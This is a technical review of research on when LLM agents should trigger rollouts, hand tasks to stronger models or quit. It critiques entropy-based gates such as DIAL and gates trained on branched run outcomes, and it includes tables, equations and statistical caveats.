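The account is plausible but hard to refute. Li and colleagues define unsuitable states as those where benefit falls as entropy rises, whatever the cause. Anyone can therefore explain a negative correlation by saying that such states are common, and a positive one by saying that they are rare. A real test has to change the share of unsuitable states first, then check whether the correlation changes as expected.

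### Changing the available evidence

Li and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen on HotpotQA. In one version, they restricted the agent's searches to a small set of passages, which should make unsuitable states more common and lower the correlation. In another, they put the correct evidence in the prompt, which should raise the correlation.

| Evidence | Success without rollouts | Correlation of benefit with entropy | Correlation of benefit with step number |
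|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 44% | +0.119 | −0.608 |
| Original | 49% | −0.041 | −0.494 |
| Supplied in the prompt | 82% | +0.311 | −0.147 |

Supplying the evidence raised the entropy correlation, as predicted. Restricting the evidence also raised the correlation, from −0.041 to +0.119, although the two-source model predicts a fall. If the original figure is −0.327, as in the main table, the rise is even larger.

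Li and colleagues treat the experiment as causal support because the strongest signal changed. It was step number when evidence was scarce and entropy when the agent had the evidence it needed. This shows that the available information affects which signal works. But the equation also predicts the sign of the entropy correlation, and one of the two changes was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

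### Early and late steps

Li and colleagues call the reversal an instance of *Simpson's paradox*. Strictly, Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend appears in every group but reverses when the groups are combined. The two-source model describes a simpler case, where the two groups have opposite trends and the combined trend follows the larger or steeper one.

Their data seem to contain a strict Simpson's paradox between early and late steps, which an appendix separates by splitting Qwen's states at the median step.

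| Environment | Early steps | Late steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.176 | −0.437 | −0.327 |
| WebShop | +0.285 | −0.006 | +0.133 |
| APPS | +0.102 | −0.144 | +0.317 |
| FEVER | +0.054 | +0.078 | −0.119 |
| TWExpress | +0.161 | +0.008 | −0.290 |

On TWExpress, entropy correlates positively with benefit in early steps and hardly at all in late ones, yet the correlation over all steps is clearly negative. This can happen if early steps have low entropy and benefit a lot from rollouts, while late steps have high entropy and benefit little. In that case, the entropy signal the gate uses mostly indicates how far the run has progressed. FEVER shows the same pattern, though the correlations within each half are too weak to be sure of their signs. On APPS, the overall correlation is higher than the correlation in either half.

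A gate that uses only entropy should follow the sign of the overall correlation. A gate that also uses the step number may need to do the opposite, because the step number already shows how far the run has got, and entropy is needed only to compare states at a similar stage. In TWExpress, such a gate might well fire more readily at high entropy, despite the correlation of −0.290.

The step number had the strongest correlation with benefit in four of the six environments, ranging in size from 0.339 on APPS to 0.619 on FEVER. A developer should test how well a gate based on step number alone works before building one on uncertainty.

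### How DIAL learns a direction

Li and colleagues built a gate called DIAL that learns from data whether each signal points towards benefit or harm. They fit it separately for each combination of environment and model.

DIAL first explores for 50 runs, tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to trigger rollouts. Random triggering matters because a system that explored only uncertain states would collect no data on whether rollouts do better in confident ones. Whenever it triggers rollouts, DIAL compares the action they select with the action the agent would have taken, starting both from the same saved state. It labels the state 1 if the selected action scores higher and 0 otherwise.

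DIAL then describes each state by a list of features. Five are the same in every environment: the step number, token entropy, the number of pieces of evidence collected, the number of available actions, and whether the agent is about to finish. A language model reads a summary of the exploration data, with examples of useful and useless rollouts, and writes a short program that extracts five more features. In WebShop, these included whether the text mentions a price. The extra features raised the success rate by 9.1 points on FEVER and by less than 2 points in every other environment.

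Finally, DIAL fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that rollouts will win:

P(rollouts win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w their weights and b a constant. A penalty on the total size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes features that don't help. The gate triggers rollouts when the probability is above a threshold. According to one appendix, the threshold is 0.5 everywhere, but according to the main text, DIAL sets it by cross-validation.

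Li and colleagues read the sign of each weight as the direction of that signal. For example, a positive weight on the number of available actions means that rollouts win more often when the agent has more actions to choose from. The sign describes this relationship with the other features held fixed, so it can differ from the sign of the plain correlation, as the TWExpress figures suggest. When two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty may also keep one and drop the other largely by chance.

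### A label that cannot record harm

In the four environments where DIAL compares five candidate actions, one of the five is the agent's own choice, so the highest score can't be lower than the score of that choice. The label is 1 when rollouts find an action that looks better and 0 when they don't, so it can't show that rollouts made things worse. The correlations with entropy use the same comparison. A negative correlation in these environments therefore means that rollouts find an apparent improvement less often at high entropy, not that they do harm there.

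Rollouts can still lower an agent's success rate. Each trial covers only three steps, so the action that looks best can lead to a dead end later. On Plancraft, Qwen succeeded 29.8% of the time without rollouts, 22.8% with rollouts at every step, and 23.3% with DIAL. DIAL triggered rollouts at about half of first steps and fewer than a fifth of late ones, but it could not learn to stop using them altogether because its training data did not show that they were harmful.

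The label can also make DIAL trigger rollouts too rarely. Suppose rollouts find a better action in 30% of similar states and make no difference in the rest. Rollouts are worth running in these states if they take little compute, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would never trigger them there.

The rollout scores come from the environment. On HotpotQA they measure how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one, which an agent in real use would not know. This helps explain why rollouts at every step raised Qwen's success there from 49% to 97%. Li and colleagues attribute negative benefit to the same model proposing the actions and judging them, but that doesn't fit these experiments, where the model doesn't score its own actions. A developer whose agent has to judge its own rollouts should expect smaller gains and possibly different signs.

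### Gates that assume a direction

Li and colleagues compared DIAL with six other rules for triggering the same rollouts. Five of the rules come from methods that use a measure of confidence or disagreement:

- **SEAG.** Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, sample ten answers and start a tree search only if the answers disagree enough.
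- **CaTS.** Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, train a model to give calibrated confidence and keep sampling until an answer reaches a target level.
- **CATTS.** Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, sample several candidate actions at each step and call on the model again as an arbiter when the votes are split.
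- **AUQ.** Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, have the agent state its confidence and its doubts, and make it reflect on those doubts when confidence falls below a threshold.
- **CoRefine.** Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *CoRefine*, train a small network to read the model's confidence over a whole answer and decide whether to accept it, re-examine it or try another approach.

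The remaining rule spends a fixed budget and ignores the agent's state.

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues measured the direction for their own intervention, so it is unfair of Li and colleagues to say that earlier work on agents took it for granted. Compared with majority voting, using the arbiter lowered success by 4.4 points on web tasks where the votes mostly agreed and raised it by 4 to 6 points where they were more divided. On 165 tasks from the benchmark WebArena-Lite, their best gate reached 47.9% success, compared with 42.8% for using the arbiter at every step and 42.4% for never using it. They chose the best threshold on the same tasks, which biases that result in the gate's favour, but the average over all the thresholds they tried was still 45.6%. Lee, Park and colleagues also checked that tree search did better than voting on school maths and science questions where the sampled answers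 disagreed.

The original CoRefine does not assume a fixed direction either. Jin, Tanno and colleagues found that wrong answers began with slightly higher confidence than right ones and ended with lower confidence, so they trained a network to use the whole sequence of confidence values. Li and colleagues describe their version of CoRefine as refining when confidence is low. Its success rate was within 2 points of SEAG's in all 18 combinations of environment and model, so it probably behaved much like a simple confidence threshold.

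Huang and colleagues also ran a rare direct test of how much calibration adds to this kind of gate. They used the same answers but stopped sampling based on either the calibrated confidence or the original model's confidence. Across three models and three datasets, calibration improved accuracy by less than 1 point in eight of the nine comparisons and by 6 points in the other. A later method, *Scaling with Confidence* (2026), still uses the signal in the same direction, sampling until one answer has a clear lead in calibrated confidence. This is reasonable for questions settled by voting, because more votes rarely change a clear majority.

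### How DIAL compares

DIAL had the highest success rate of the seven gates in 16 of the 18 combinations. In the other two, both with Llama, it tied for first on Plancraft and came second on FEVER. Some of its leads were large. It succeeded 57.3% of the time on WebShop with Phi, against 43.0% for the next best gate, and 94.8% of the time on TWExpress with Llama, against 76.5%. But half of the 16 leads were smaller than 2 percentage points, and each result averages only three runs.

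The table gives success rates for Qwen, including two simple policies that use no gate.

| Environment | Never roll out | Always roll out | DIAL | Best other gate | DIAL with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 58.2% |
| WebShop | 7.2% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 35.7% | 20.6% |
| FEVER | 37.0% | 59.8% | 49.8% | 48.2% | 13.0% |
| TWExpress | 67.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
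| Plancraft | 29.8% | 22.8% | 23.3% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| APPS | 60.5% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 69.0% | 70.5% |

WebShop is the only environment where DIAL beats both simple policies, and there it leads by less than a point. DIAL's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens than rolling out at every step. On WebShop it used 2.5 times as many tokens as an agent without rollouts, while rolling out at every step used 5.6 times as many. On FEVER it used 92% as many tokens as constant rollouts, and its success rate was 10 points lower. The gap in success rate may be much larger, because another table lists constant rollouts on FEVER at 99.8% instead of 59.8%.

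A developer could switch rollouts on for five of these environments and off for Plancraft. By the figures in the table, this would average 68.1% success at 6.8 times the base token use, while DIAL averages 64.0% at 5.9 times. DIAL therefore uses about 14% fewer tokens but loses 4 points of success. The better choice depends on the price of tokens. However, the on-off switch needs only a pilot, and five of the six differences are so large that even a small pilot should detect them. To justify the extra work, a gate for individual steps should have to beat this switch after accounting for token use.

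The comparison also does not separate a gate's direction from how often it fires. AUQ succeeded 95.0% of the time on HotpotQA with Qwen and only 31.2% with Phi, which Li and colleagues attribute to its fixed direction. The same drop could occur if Phi nearly always reported high confidence, so that AUQ seldom fired. On TWExpress with Phi, CaTS used no more tokens than an agent without rollouts, so it seems never to have fired. Its threshold was wrong for that model, whatever its direction. When rollouts help almost everywhere, a gate that rarely fires will do badly even if it picks the right states. The comparison did not include a gate that fired at random as often as DIAL, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

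### Reversing the weights and enlarging the gate

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of direction by reversing the sign of every weight in DIAL and leaving the rest of the gate unchanged. Success on FEVER fell from 49.8% to 13.0%, 24 points below the agent without rollouts. Triggering rollouts in the wrong states therefore did harm on FEVER, even though the training label could not have recorded it.

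Li and colleagues conclude that a gate with the wrong direction does worse than no gate wherever the signal is strong, but their figures support this only for FEVER. The reversed gate scored 58.2% on HotpotQA, 37 points below DIAL but 9 points above the 49.0% without rollouts. On WebShop it scored 20.6%, almost three times the 7.2% without rollouts. Across the six environments, it did worse than no gate only on FEVER and Plancraft, and on Plancraft the gate with the correct weights did too. It lost most of the available gain on HotpotQA and WebShop, but kept about half of it on APPS and 90% on TWExpress.

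They also report that the damage grows with the strength of the signal. The pattern looks neat partly because that comparison uses the entropy correlation, 0.290, as the signal strength for TWExpress. The strongest signal in TWExpress is the step number, at 0.477, which is stronger than any signal in WebShop. Yet reversing the weights lowered performance by 2.8 points in TWExpress and 23.2 in WebShop. This difference makes sense because rollouts help so reliably in TWExpress that it hardly matters which states receive them.

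The test reverses all the features together, so it provides little evidence about entropy in particular. In most environments, the step number probably accounts for much of the loss.

Li and colleagues also compared the logistic regression gate on HotpotQA with a small neural network and a probe that reads all 2,560 values of the model's hidden state. All three gates reached about 95%. With the direction reversed, the neural network scored 45.3% and the logistic regression 62.0%, so the more flexible gate did more harm.

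This is good evidence that a flexible gate cannot make up for a wrong direction. It is weaker evidence that a simple gate is enough, because rolling out at every step already scores 97% on HotpotQA, which leaves little room for any gate to score higher. Elsewhere, the hidden state was clearly more informative than the simple features. It predicted DIAL's label with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.74 on Plancraft, and 0.99 compared with 0.92 on WebShop.

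### What a single score can still do

Li and colleagues argue that a gate needs several features because no gate that uses only an uncertainty score can be safe in every setting, unless it never fires. Their proof applies the same fixed gate to two settings, one where the score points towards benefit and one where it points towards harm.

Fitting a gate separately in each setting avoids the problem. Suppose a developer has measured the average benefit at each level of entropy for one model in one environment. A gate that fires only at the levels where the average is positive can't do worse than never firing, apart from errors in the measurements and any effect that one rollout has on later ones. The entropy score alone is therefore enough to learn whether the signal points towards benefit or harm. The gate will still treat helpful and harmful states alike when they have the same entropy,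 so it will miss whatever a better feature could have gained by telling them apart.

The two-source equations even favour the usual direction. If a share p of the states at every level of entropy is unsuitable, the average benefit at entropy H is

H × [β − (α + β)p]

The bracket doesn't depend on H, so the benefit has the same sign at every level of entropy. If the bracket is positive and each rollout carries a penalty c, the best rule based only on entropy is to fire when H is above c divided by the bracket. If the bracket is negative, the best rule is never to fire. An ordinary gate that fires at high entropy can follow either rule, given the right threshold. Under these equations, firing only at low entropy is never the best rule.

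For that to be the right rule, rollouts must have some benefit that doesn't depend on entropy and that shrinks as entropy rises:

benefit = u − αH

For example, with u = 0.5 and α = 0.4, rollouts help whenever H is below 1.25. HotpotQA seems closer to this case, since rollouts nearly double Qwen's success rate there despite the negative correlation in the main table.

The sign of a correlation therefore isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. Rollouts can help in every state even when the correlation is negative, and do harm in every state even when it is positive. The developer needs to know how large the benefit is, and whether it is positive at all, as well as how it changes with the signal.

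### Estimating the sign before setting a threshold

The check requires running the task twice from each of several randomly chosen states, once with the intervention and once without, using the same model, environment and intervention as the final system. Both runs should continue to the end of the task so that the comparison includes late damage. Each pair scores +1 if only the run with the intervention succeeds, −1 if only the run without it succeeds, and 0 if both have the same result.

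The developer can sort the pairs by the signal, split them into thirds and calculate the average benefit in each. The averages show how large the benefit is and whether it rises or falls with the signal, and they can reveal patterns that a correlation would miss. For classification tasks, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports an inverted U, in which drawing 16 samples brings almost no gain at low entropy and the largest gains at intermediate entropy. The correlation between entropy and benefit could then be close to zero, even though a gate that fired in the middle third would do well.

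| Average benefit, after cost | What to do |
|---|---|
| Positive in every third | Always intervene, or look for a better signal |
| Negative in every third | Never intervene |
| Positive only at high uncertainty | Fire above a threshold |
| Positive only at low uncertainty | Fire below a threshold |
| Positive only in the middle | Fire between two thresholds |
| Too uncertain to tell the thirds apart | Use the overall average to choose always or never |

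To find the margin of error, the developer should repeatedly resample whole runs, not individual states, because states from the same run tend to share a result. If 30% of independent pairs change result, estimating the difference between the top and bottom thirds to within 10 points takes about 230 pairs in each third, and estimating it to within 20 points takes about 60. Most developers will therefore have enough pairs to detect a strong reversal but not to confirm a weak slope.

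If there is enough data, the developer should repeat the comparison separately for early and late steps, because a signal's meaning can change within a run. In the research tasks of *Last Step Matters*, stated confidence correlated with correctness at less than 0.15 during the five steps before the agent last changed its line of search. Five steps after the change, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. A threshold fitted to the whole run would average over both periods.

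The developer should also repeat the check whenever the model changes. Otherwise, someone who fitted an entropy gate to Phi on FEVER and then switched to Llama would keep a rule that triggers rollouts in the states where they help Llama least.

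## Training the gate on what happens with and without the intervention

Running the task from the same states with and without an intervention shows whether a signal predicts benefit from the intervention. The same pairs of runs can also train a model to predict, from a state's features, how each choice would turn out. Zhang and colleagues trained gates this way and compared them with gates trained to predict failure. Switching from predicting failure to predicting the outcome of each choice, with everything else held fixed, recovered about four fifths of the utility lost to bad decisions.

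### How branching produces training data

The gate can let the agent continue, hand the task to a more capable helper, or quit. Most of the experiments use household tasks from ALFWorld, with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as the agents.

1. Run the agent on a task without help and record every step.
2. Pick the states to branch from. The main experiment uses two per task.
3. Restart the task and replay the recorded actions up to the chosen state. Discard the state if the replay differs from the recording at any step.
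4. From that state, let the agent continue to the end. Then restore the state and hand the task to the helper. Quitting needs no run because it always scores zero.
5. Score each branch. A success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for every further step.
6. Divide the tasks into one set for training, one for choosing thresholds and one for testing. All the states from a run go into the same set, and no test task appears in the other two.
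7. Train a model to predict the outcomes of the branches, choose the thresholds, and try the gate on the test states.

The model uses only information available at the moment of decision. On ALFWorld, this is 26 features, including the step number, the number of available commands, the type of action the agent proposes, whether a command has just had no effect, and the agent's stated confidence. Branching happens only during development. In use, the gate decides in 1.4 milliseconds without trying out an action first.

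Zhang and colleagues judge a gate by its *regret*, the utility it loses compared with the best branch. Over N test states, this is

regret = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxₐ uₐ(hᵢ) − u_chosen(hᵢ)]

where uₐ(hᵢ) is the score of action a from state hᵢ. If a handoff would have scored 0.85 and the gate quits, the regret in that state is 0.85.

A system can also learn which steps to leave out by the same method. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a fixed workflow in which language models plan, solve, verify and summarise. They ran it with and without a given component and trained a model to predict when leaving the component out would do no harm. On competition maths, skipping the verifier when the model predicted no harm cut token use by 25%, while accuracy went from 65.2% to 66.4%. They also prove that the model could not have learned this from logs of the full workflow alone.

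### States that are hard to restore

Text games are easy to replay, but coding agents are harder because they work with files and running programs that affect each other. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some widely used agent frameworks restore the files with Git, a version-control tool, but leave the running programs unchanged, so the two no longer match. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists further obstacles: hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change over time. A record of the agent's text can't restore any of these. Checking a replay against the original run catches a mismatch only if it affects what the agent observes before the branch.

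Where replay is impossible, a developer can sometimes see both outcomes by having the agent answer before it gets help. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) built a gate this way in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. It calls for support whenever a score is above a threshold, and otherwise with a small fixed probability, much as DIAL triggers rollouts at random while exploring. If that probability is 5%, each low-scoring case that gets support counts 20 times in the updates, to stand in for the low-scoring cases that don't. The gate learns to predict whether support will improve the answer, and adjusts its threshold to limit how often it misses cases that support would have improved.

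Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, table lookup, household planning and maths, with three models each. They set the target rate of missed cases to match each model's own rate when it decided for itself when to ask for support. In all 12 combinations of task and model, versions that learned from a numerical representation of the input asked for support less often than the model did. A version that only put a threshold on the model's confidence sometimes asked less often than the model and sometimes far more often.

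This gate does not count cases where support turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it suits support that rarely does harm. Training it also requires the answers both with and without support. After a handoff in the middle of a run, the second is missing because nobody learns how the original agent would have finished.

### The price and noise of the branches

On ALFWorld, running both branches from a state took 2.08 times as long as just letting the agent continue. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it took 2.04 times as long. These figures exclude the time needed to reach the state. When Zhang and colleagues branched from six states spread over each run, one repetition of the experiment took between 4 and 17 hours, most of it spent on replay.

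A developer can train the gate without running every branch. In a separate experiment, the gate could also ask the agent to replan, and the helper was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues let the agent continue from all 240 training states. Each state had two more possible branches, one for replanning and one for a handoff, for a total of 480. The researchers trained a gate on some of these extra branches and measured how much of the improvement over a failure-triggered gate it kept.

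| Extra branches run | Improvement kept, branches chosen uniformly | Improvement kept, branches chosen where predictions were least certain |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (10%) | 61% | 76% |
| 120 (25%) | 79% | 92% |
| 480 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

To find the least certain predictions, they used a *random forest*, which averages many small decision trees, and picked the branches on which the trees disagreed most. Running a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the improvement. The total falls only by half, from 720 branches to 360, because the agent still has to continue from every state. Part of the improvement comes from the option to replan, which the failure-triggered gate did not have.

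Each branch is normally a single run, so its result depends partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running both actions five more times from 72 states in each of the two simulations. Averaging the repeats changed the best action in 3 of the ALFWorld states and 6 of the ScienceWorld states, mostly where the two actions were nearly tied. The labels in *Agents' Last Doubt* were much less stable. Repeating the labelling with different random seeds changed the best action in 345 of 725 states, probably because choices such as asking the user and looking something up often lead to similar results.

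Training can tolerate noise of this kind, since a model fitted to many noisy outcomes can still learn their averages, but the noise inflates regret. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, independently. The better of two single runs succeeds 75% of the time, so even a perfect gate, which succeeds 50% of the time, appears to lose 25 points. The inflation is the same for every gate tested on the same branches, so comparisons between gates remain fair. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) suggests a useful control in which the agent's own decision is resampled at the same state to measure how much the outcome varies when nothing else has changed.

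A systematic error in scoring is more dangerous. In a second environment, *Agents' Last Doubt* stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns, and the environment gave zero to any run that had not ended by itself. Only handoffs, which ended the run immediately, could score above zero. The trained gate handed off at all 6,771 test decisions.

### Changing only the label

The central experiment varied only the training label to test how much that choice matters. Zhang and colleagues gave every gate the same 26 features and the same random forest, which reduced the features to one predicted number. Two thresholds divided the range of that number into three parts, one for each action. For each label, they used the thresholds and order of actions that worked best on the validation states.

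The main experiment covers 26 repetitions with different models and random seeds, and 84 different test tasks. The second covers eight repetitions, with six states from each run. In both, the helper is the simulation's built-in planner, which takes over until it finishes the task or reaches the 20-step limit.

| Training label | Regret, main experiment | Regret, six states per run |
|---|---|---|
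| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility of the handoff minus utility of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both utilities, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

The first two labels describe only what happens if the agent continues, and they do far worse than the others. The last row needs a different decision rule, because it compares two predictions. The difference in results between predicting the handoff's success and predicting its utility is too small to matter. It almost disappeared with other random seeds, and the order reversed in the second experiment.

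The failure label did badly even though the failure score was a decent predictor, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06 in a closely related version of the gate. Poor thresholds explain some of the loss, since each repetition had only 4 to 20 validation states for choosing them. When Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for that version using the test results themselves, its regret fell from 0.506 to 0.275. Even with this unrealistic advantage, its regret was almost three times that of the handoff-utility label, whose thresholds were chosen on the small validation sets.

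### Why the plain difference does worse

The difference between the two utilities performs worse than the utility of the handoff alone, even though that difference is the benefit of the handoff, because there is also the option to quit. Suppose that every branch takes ten more steps.

| What would happen | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Best action | Handoff minus continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
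| Both succeed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | Continue | −0.05 |
| Only the helper succeeds | −1.10 | 0.85 | 0 | Hand off | +1.95 |
| Both fail | −1.10 | −1.15 | 0 | Quit | −0.05 |
| Only the agent succeeds | 0.90 | −1.15 | 0 | Continue | −2.05 |

The difference is −0.05 whether the agent and helper would both succeed or both fail, so a gate that receives only the difference has to treat these two cases alike. If it continues in both cases, it loses 1.10 when the agent and helper would fail, and if it quits in both, it loses 0.90 when the agent would have succeeded.

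The utility of the handoff separates those two states. It doesn't show whether the agent would also succeed in states where the helper would succeed, but handing off in all of them loses only 0.05 when the agent didn't need help. It leads to a serious mistake only when the agent would succeed and the helper would fail, which should be rare when the helper is an expert planner.

The result of 0.152 therefore doesn't count against benefit as the criterion when the only choices are to continue or hand off.

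Experiments with weaker helpers support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced between 10% and 40% of the planner's steps with random ones, every label that included the handoff's outcome still beat the failure label. They then stopped the planner after two or three steps and scored the task in the state it had reached. A helper like that probably fails in many states where the agent would have completed the task. With the two-step planner, regret was 0.232 for the failure label, 0.316 for the handoff-utility label, and 0.106 when the gate predicted both utilities.

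The choice in these experiments was mostly between handing off and quitting. In the second experiment, handing off was best in 78% of states, quitting in 13% and continuing in only 9%. Handing off every time had a regret of 0.263, slightly better than the 0.286 of the failure-triggered gate as Zhang and colleagues would deploy it. Their full method, which trains a gate on the branch outcomes and picks a decision rule on the validation states, clearly beat handing off every time, with a regret of 0.088.

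In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared labels in a simpler setting, where a small model answers multiple-choice questions and can pass some of them to a larger one. With the same features and a quarter of the questions passed on, accuracy was 66.1% when the gate predicted the small model's errors, 66.5% when it predicted rescues, and 67.6% when it predicted rescues minus disruptions. This order is expected, but the paper's figures conflict. It reports that 69% of the questions passed on were rescues, which would be about 17% of all questions, but also that the larger model could rescue only 12.4% of all questions. The result is therefore weak support for the ALFWorld finding.

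### What recalibration changed

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better calibration would help. They recalibrated the agent's stated confidence and the learned failure score, each with isotonic regression and with *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. They chose new thresholds after each recalibration. This test pools states from all the repetitions, so its regrets are not comparable with those above.

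| Score | Recalibration | Calibration error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | 0.463 | 0.318 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.006 | 0.318 |
| | Isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.318 |
| Learned failure score | None | 0.060 | 0.358 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.358 |
| | Isotonic regression | 0.097 | 0.462 |

Platt scaling almost eliminated the calibration error of stated confidence, but regret stayed at 0.318. Before recalibration, stated confidence was by far the worse calibrated of the two scores, yet it led to slightly better decisions. It is unsurprising that Platt scaling did not change the confidence gate's regret, but isotonic regression, which can merge states, did not change it either. The gate may have been taking the same action in almost every case, so that no recalibration could have made much difference.

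Among ALFWorld states with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed throughout that range, so no threshold could separate them. A gate that took the same action in all of these states would be wrong more than half the time, however accurately the score predicted failure.

### A live test with a real handoff

The offline experiments use an expert planner that no real application would have. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper. They trained the gates on branches that used the same helper and kept the gates fixed during the test. After each step, the gate could let the agent continue, hand the task to GPT-5.4 to finish, or quit.

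| Policy | Success | Failure | Quit | Handed off | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Failure-triggered gate | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | −0.146 |
| Gate trained on branch outcomes | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 35.0% | +0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

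The gate trained on branch outcomes had a higher success rate than the failure-triggered gate and called GPT-5.4 less often. Since it handed off only 35% of the tasks, the small agent must have finished at least 10% of all tasks on its own. Its 5-point lead over always handing off could be chance with 300 tasks, but it made only about a third as many handoffs.

Utility was 0.166 higher than with the failure-triggered gate. Zhang and colleagues resampled the six repetitions of the test to get a 95% interval of 0.153 to 0.176. That interval is probably too narrow, because 300 independent tasks would leave a margin of at least 0.04 on either side. The improvement would still be clear with a margin twice that size.

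The size of the measured improvement depends on the penalty for failure. About 0.08 of it comes from extra successes and 0.09 from fewer failures, while changes in the penalties for handoffs and steps nearly cancel out. If a failure counted the same as quitting, the same runs would give the gate a lead of about 0.07. With the current penalty, quitting immediately on every task scores only 0.03 less than the best gate. Success rates are also low, possibly because of a tight step limit. Agents that never handed off averaged 19.9 steps, which suggests that most of them reached a limit of 20.

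It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to quit. The two gates quit about equally often, but they may have quit on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects would take further comparisons, such as testing a trained gate that can only continue or quit, and giving every gate the same number of handoffs.

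### Where the gain is small

The table compares the failure-triggered gate with the gate trained on branch outcomes in four settings. The large gains are mostly on ALFWorld. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Setting | Intervention | Reduction in regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Expert planner finishes the task | 0.396 | 0.310 to 0.488 |
| ScienceWorld | Three correct actions, then the agent resumes | 0.076 | 0.030 to 0.130 |
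| GSM8K | The same model answers again with a calculation | 0.029 | 0.006 to 0.053 |
| HotpotQA | The same model answers again with a search | 0.019 | −0.020 to 0.061 |

The gain on ScienceWorld also depends on a low handoff penalty. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.20 eliminated the gain there, but only reduced it from 0.320 to 0.252 on ALFWorld.

A gate can add little if the intervention it controls rarely helps. In small ALFWorld trials, Zhang and colleagues tested an intervention that asked the agent to reconsider or replan, rather than one that handed the task over. Three of the four versions did not beat continuing in any of the eight states tested, and the fourth did so in only one. Every trained gate selected quitting. A simple pilot would have shown that this intervention was not worth training a gate for.

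Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, found that the benefit of intervening in software agents' runs depended mostly on the form of the intervention. They stopped runs that a small monitor predicted would fail and restarted them with the same model. Restarting from scratch raised the share of issues resolved from 66.6% to only 66.8%, while their own recovery method raised it to 71.8%. Labels collected with one kind of restart would therefore be a poor guide to the other, and a developer who changes the intervention should collect new branches.

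Changing the agent may matter less, at least when the helper takes over completely. When Zhang and colleagues trained a gate on Qwen's runs and tested it on Llama's, or the reverse, the switch changed its regret by at most 0.05 in all four settings. This makes sense on ALFWorld, because whether a planner can still finish a task depends mainly on the state of the household and little on which model left it that way. But the comparison is small and some tasks may appear in both training and testing, so it does not overturn the evidence from FEVER that a signal's meaning can reverse between models.

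The gains on GSM8K and HotpotQA could be small because the intervention was too weak or because the failure score was already good enough. To find out, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second answer with the correct one and retrained the gates. The gain over the failure-triggered gate rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited the gain there. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that the failure score was already good enough.

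This test cannot show that the failure score lacks information, because when an intervention always works, the probability of failure is enough to decide whether to intervene. With the scoring used in these two settings, the gate should intervene whenever that probability is above 1/15. The remaining difference between the gates comes from how well each one estimates the probability and finds that threshold.

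## When predicting need works better than predicting benefit

On ALFWorld, gates trained on branch outcomes made far better decisions than gates trained to predict failure, but training on benefit may not always be the better choice. Benefit is the difference between two uncertain quantities, and measuring it takes runs both with and without the intervention. Need is how likely the agent is to do badly without the intervention. It is much easier to learn because ordinary logs may already contain thousands of examples. When data are scarce, a good estimate of need can lead to better decisions than a noisy estimate of benefit.

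### How much harder benefit is to estimate

Suppose an agent fails in 60 of 100 runs. The *standard error* of that failure rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

To measure benefit with the same 100 runs, the developer has to use the intervention in half of them. If the failure rate is close to 60% in both halves, the standard error of the difference is

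√(0.24/50 + 0.24/50) = 9.8 points

Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so the developer would need 400 runs to measure the benefit as precisely as the failure rate.

A gate also needs an estimate of how benefit differs between states, which is even harder to get. With 100 runs split evenly between two kinds of state, the difference in failure rates has a standard error of 9.8 points. The difference in benefits has a standard error of 19.6 points, because it combines four averages of only 25 runs each.

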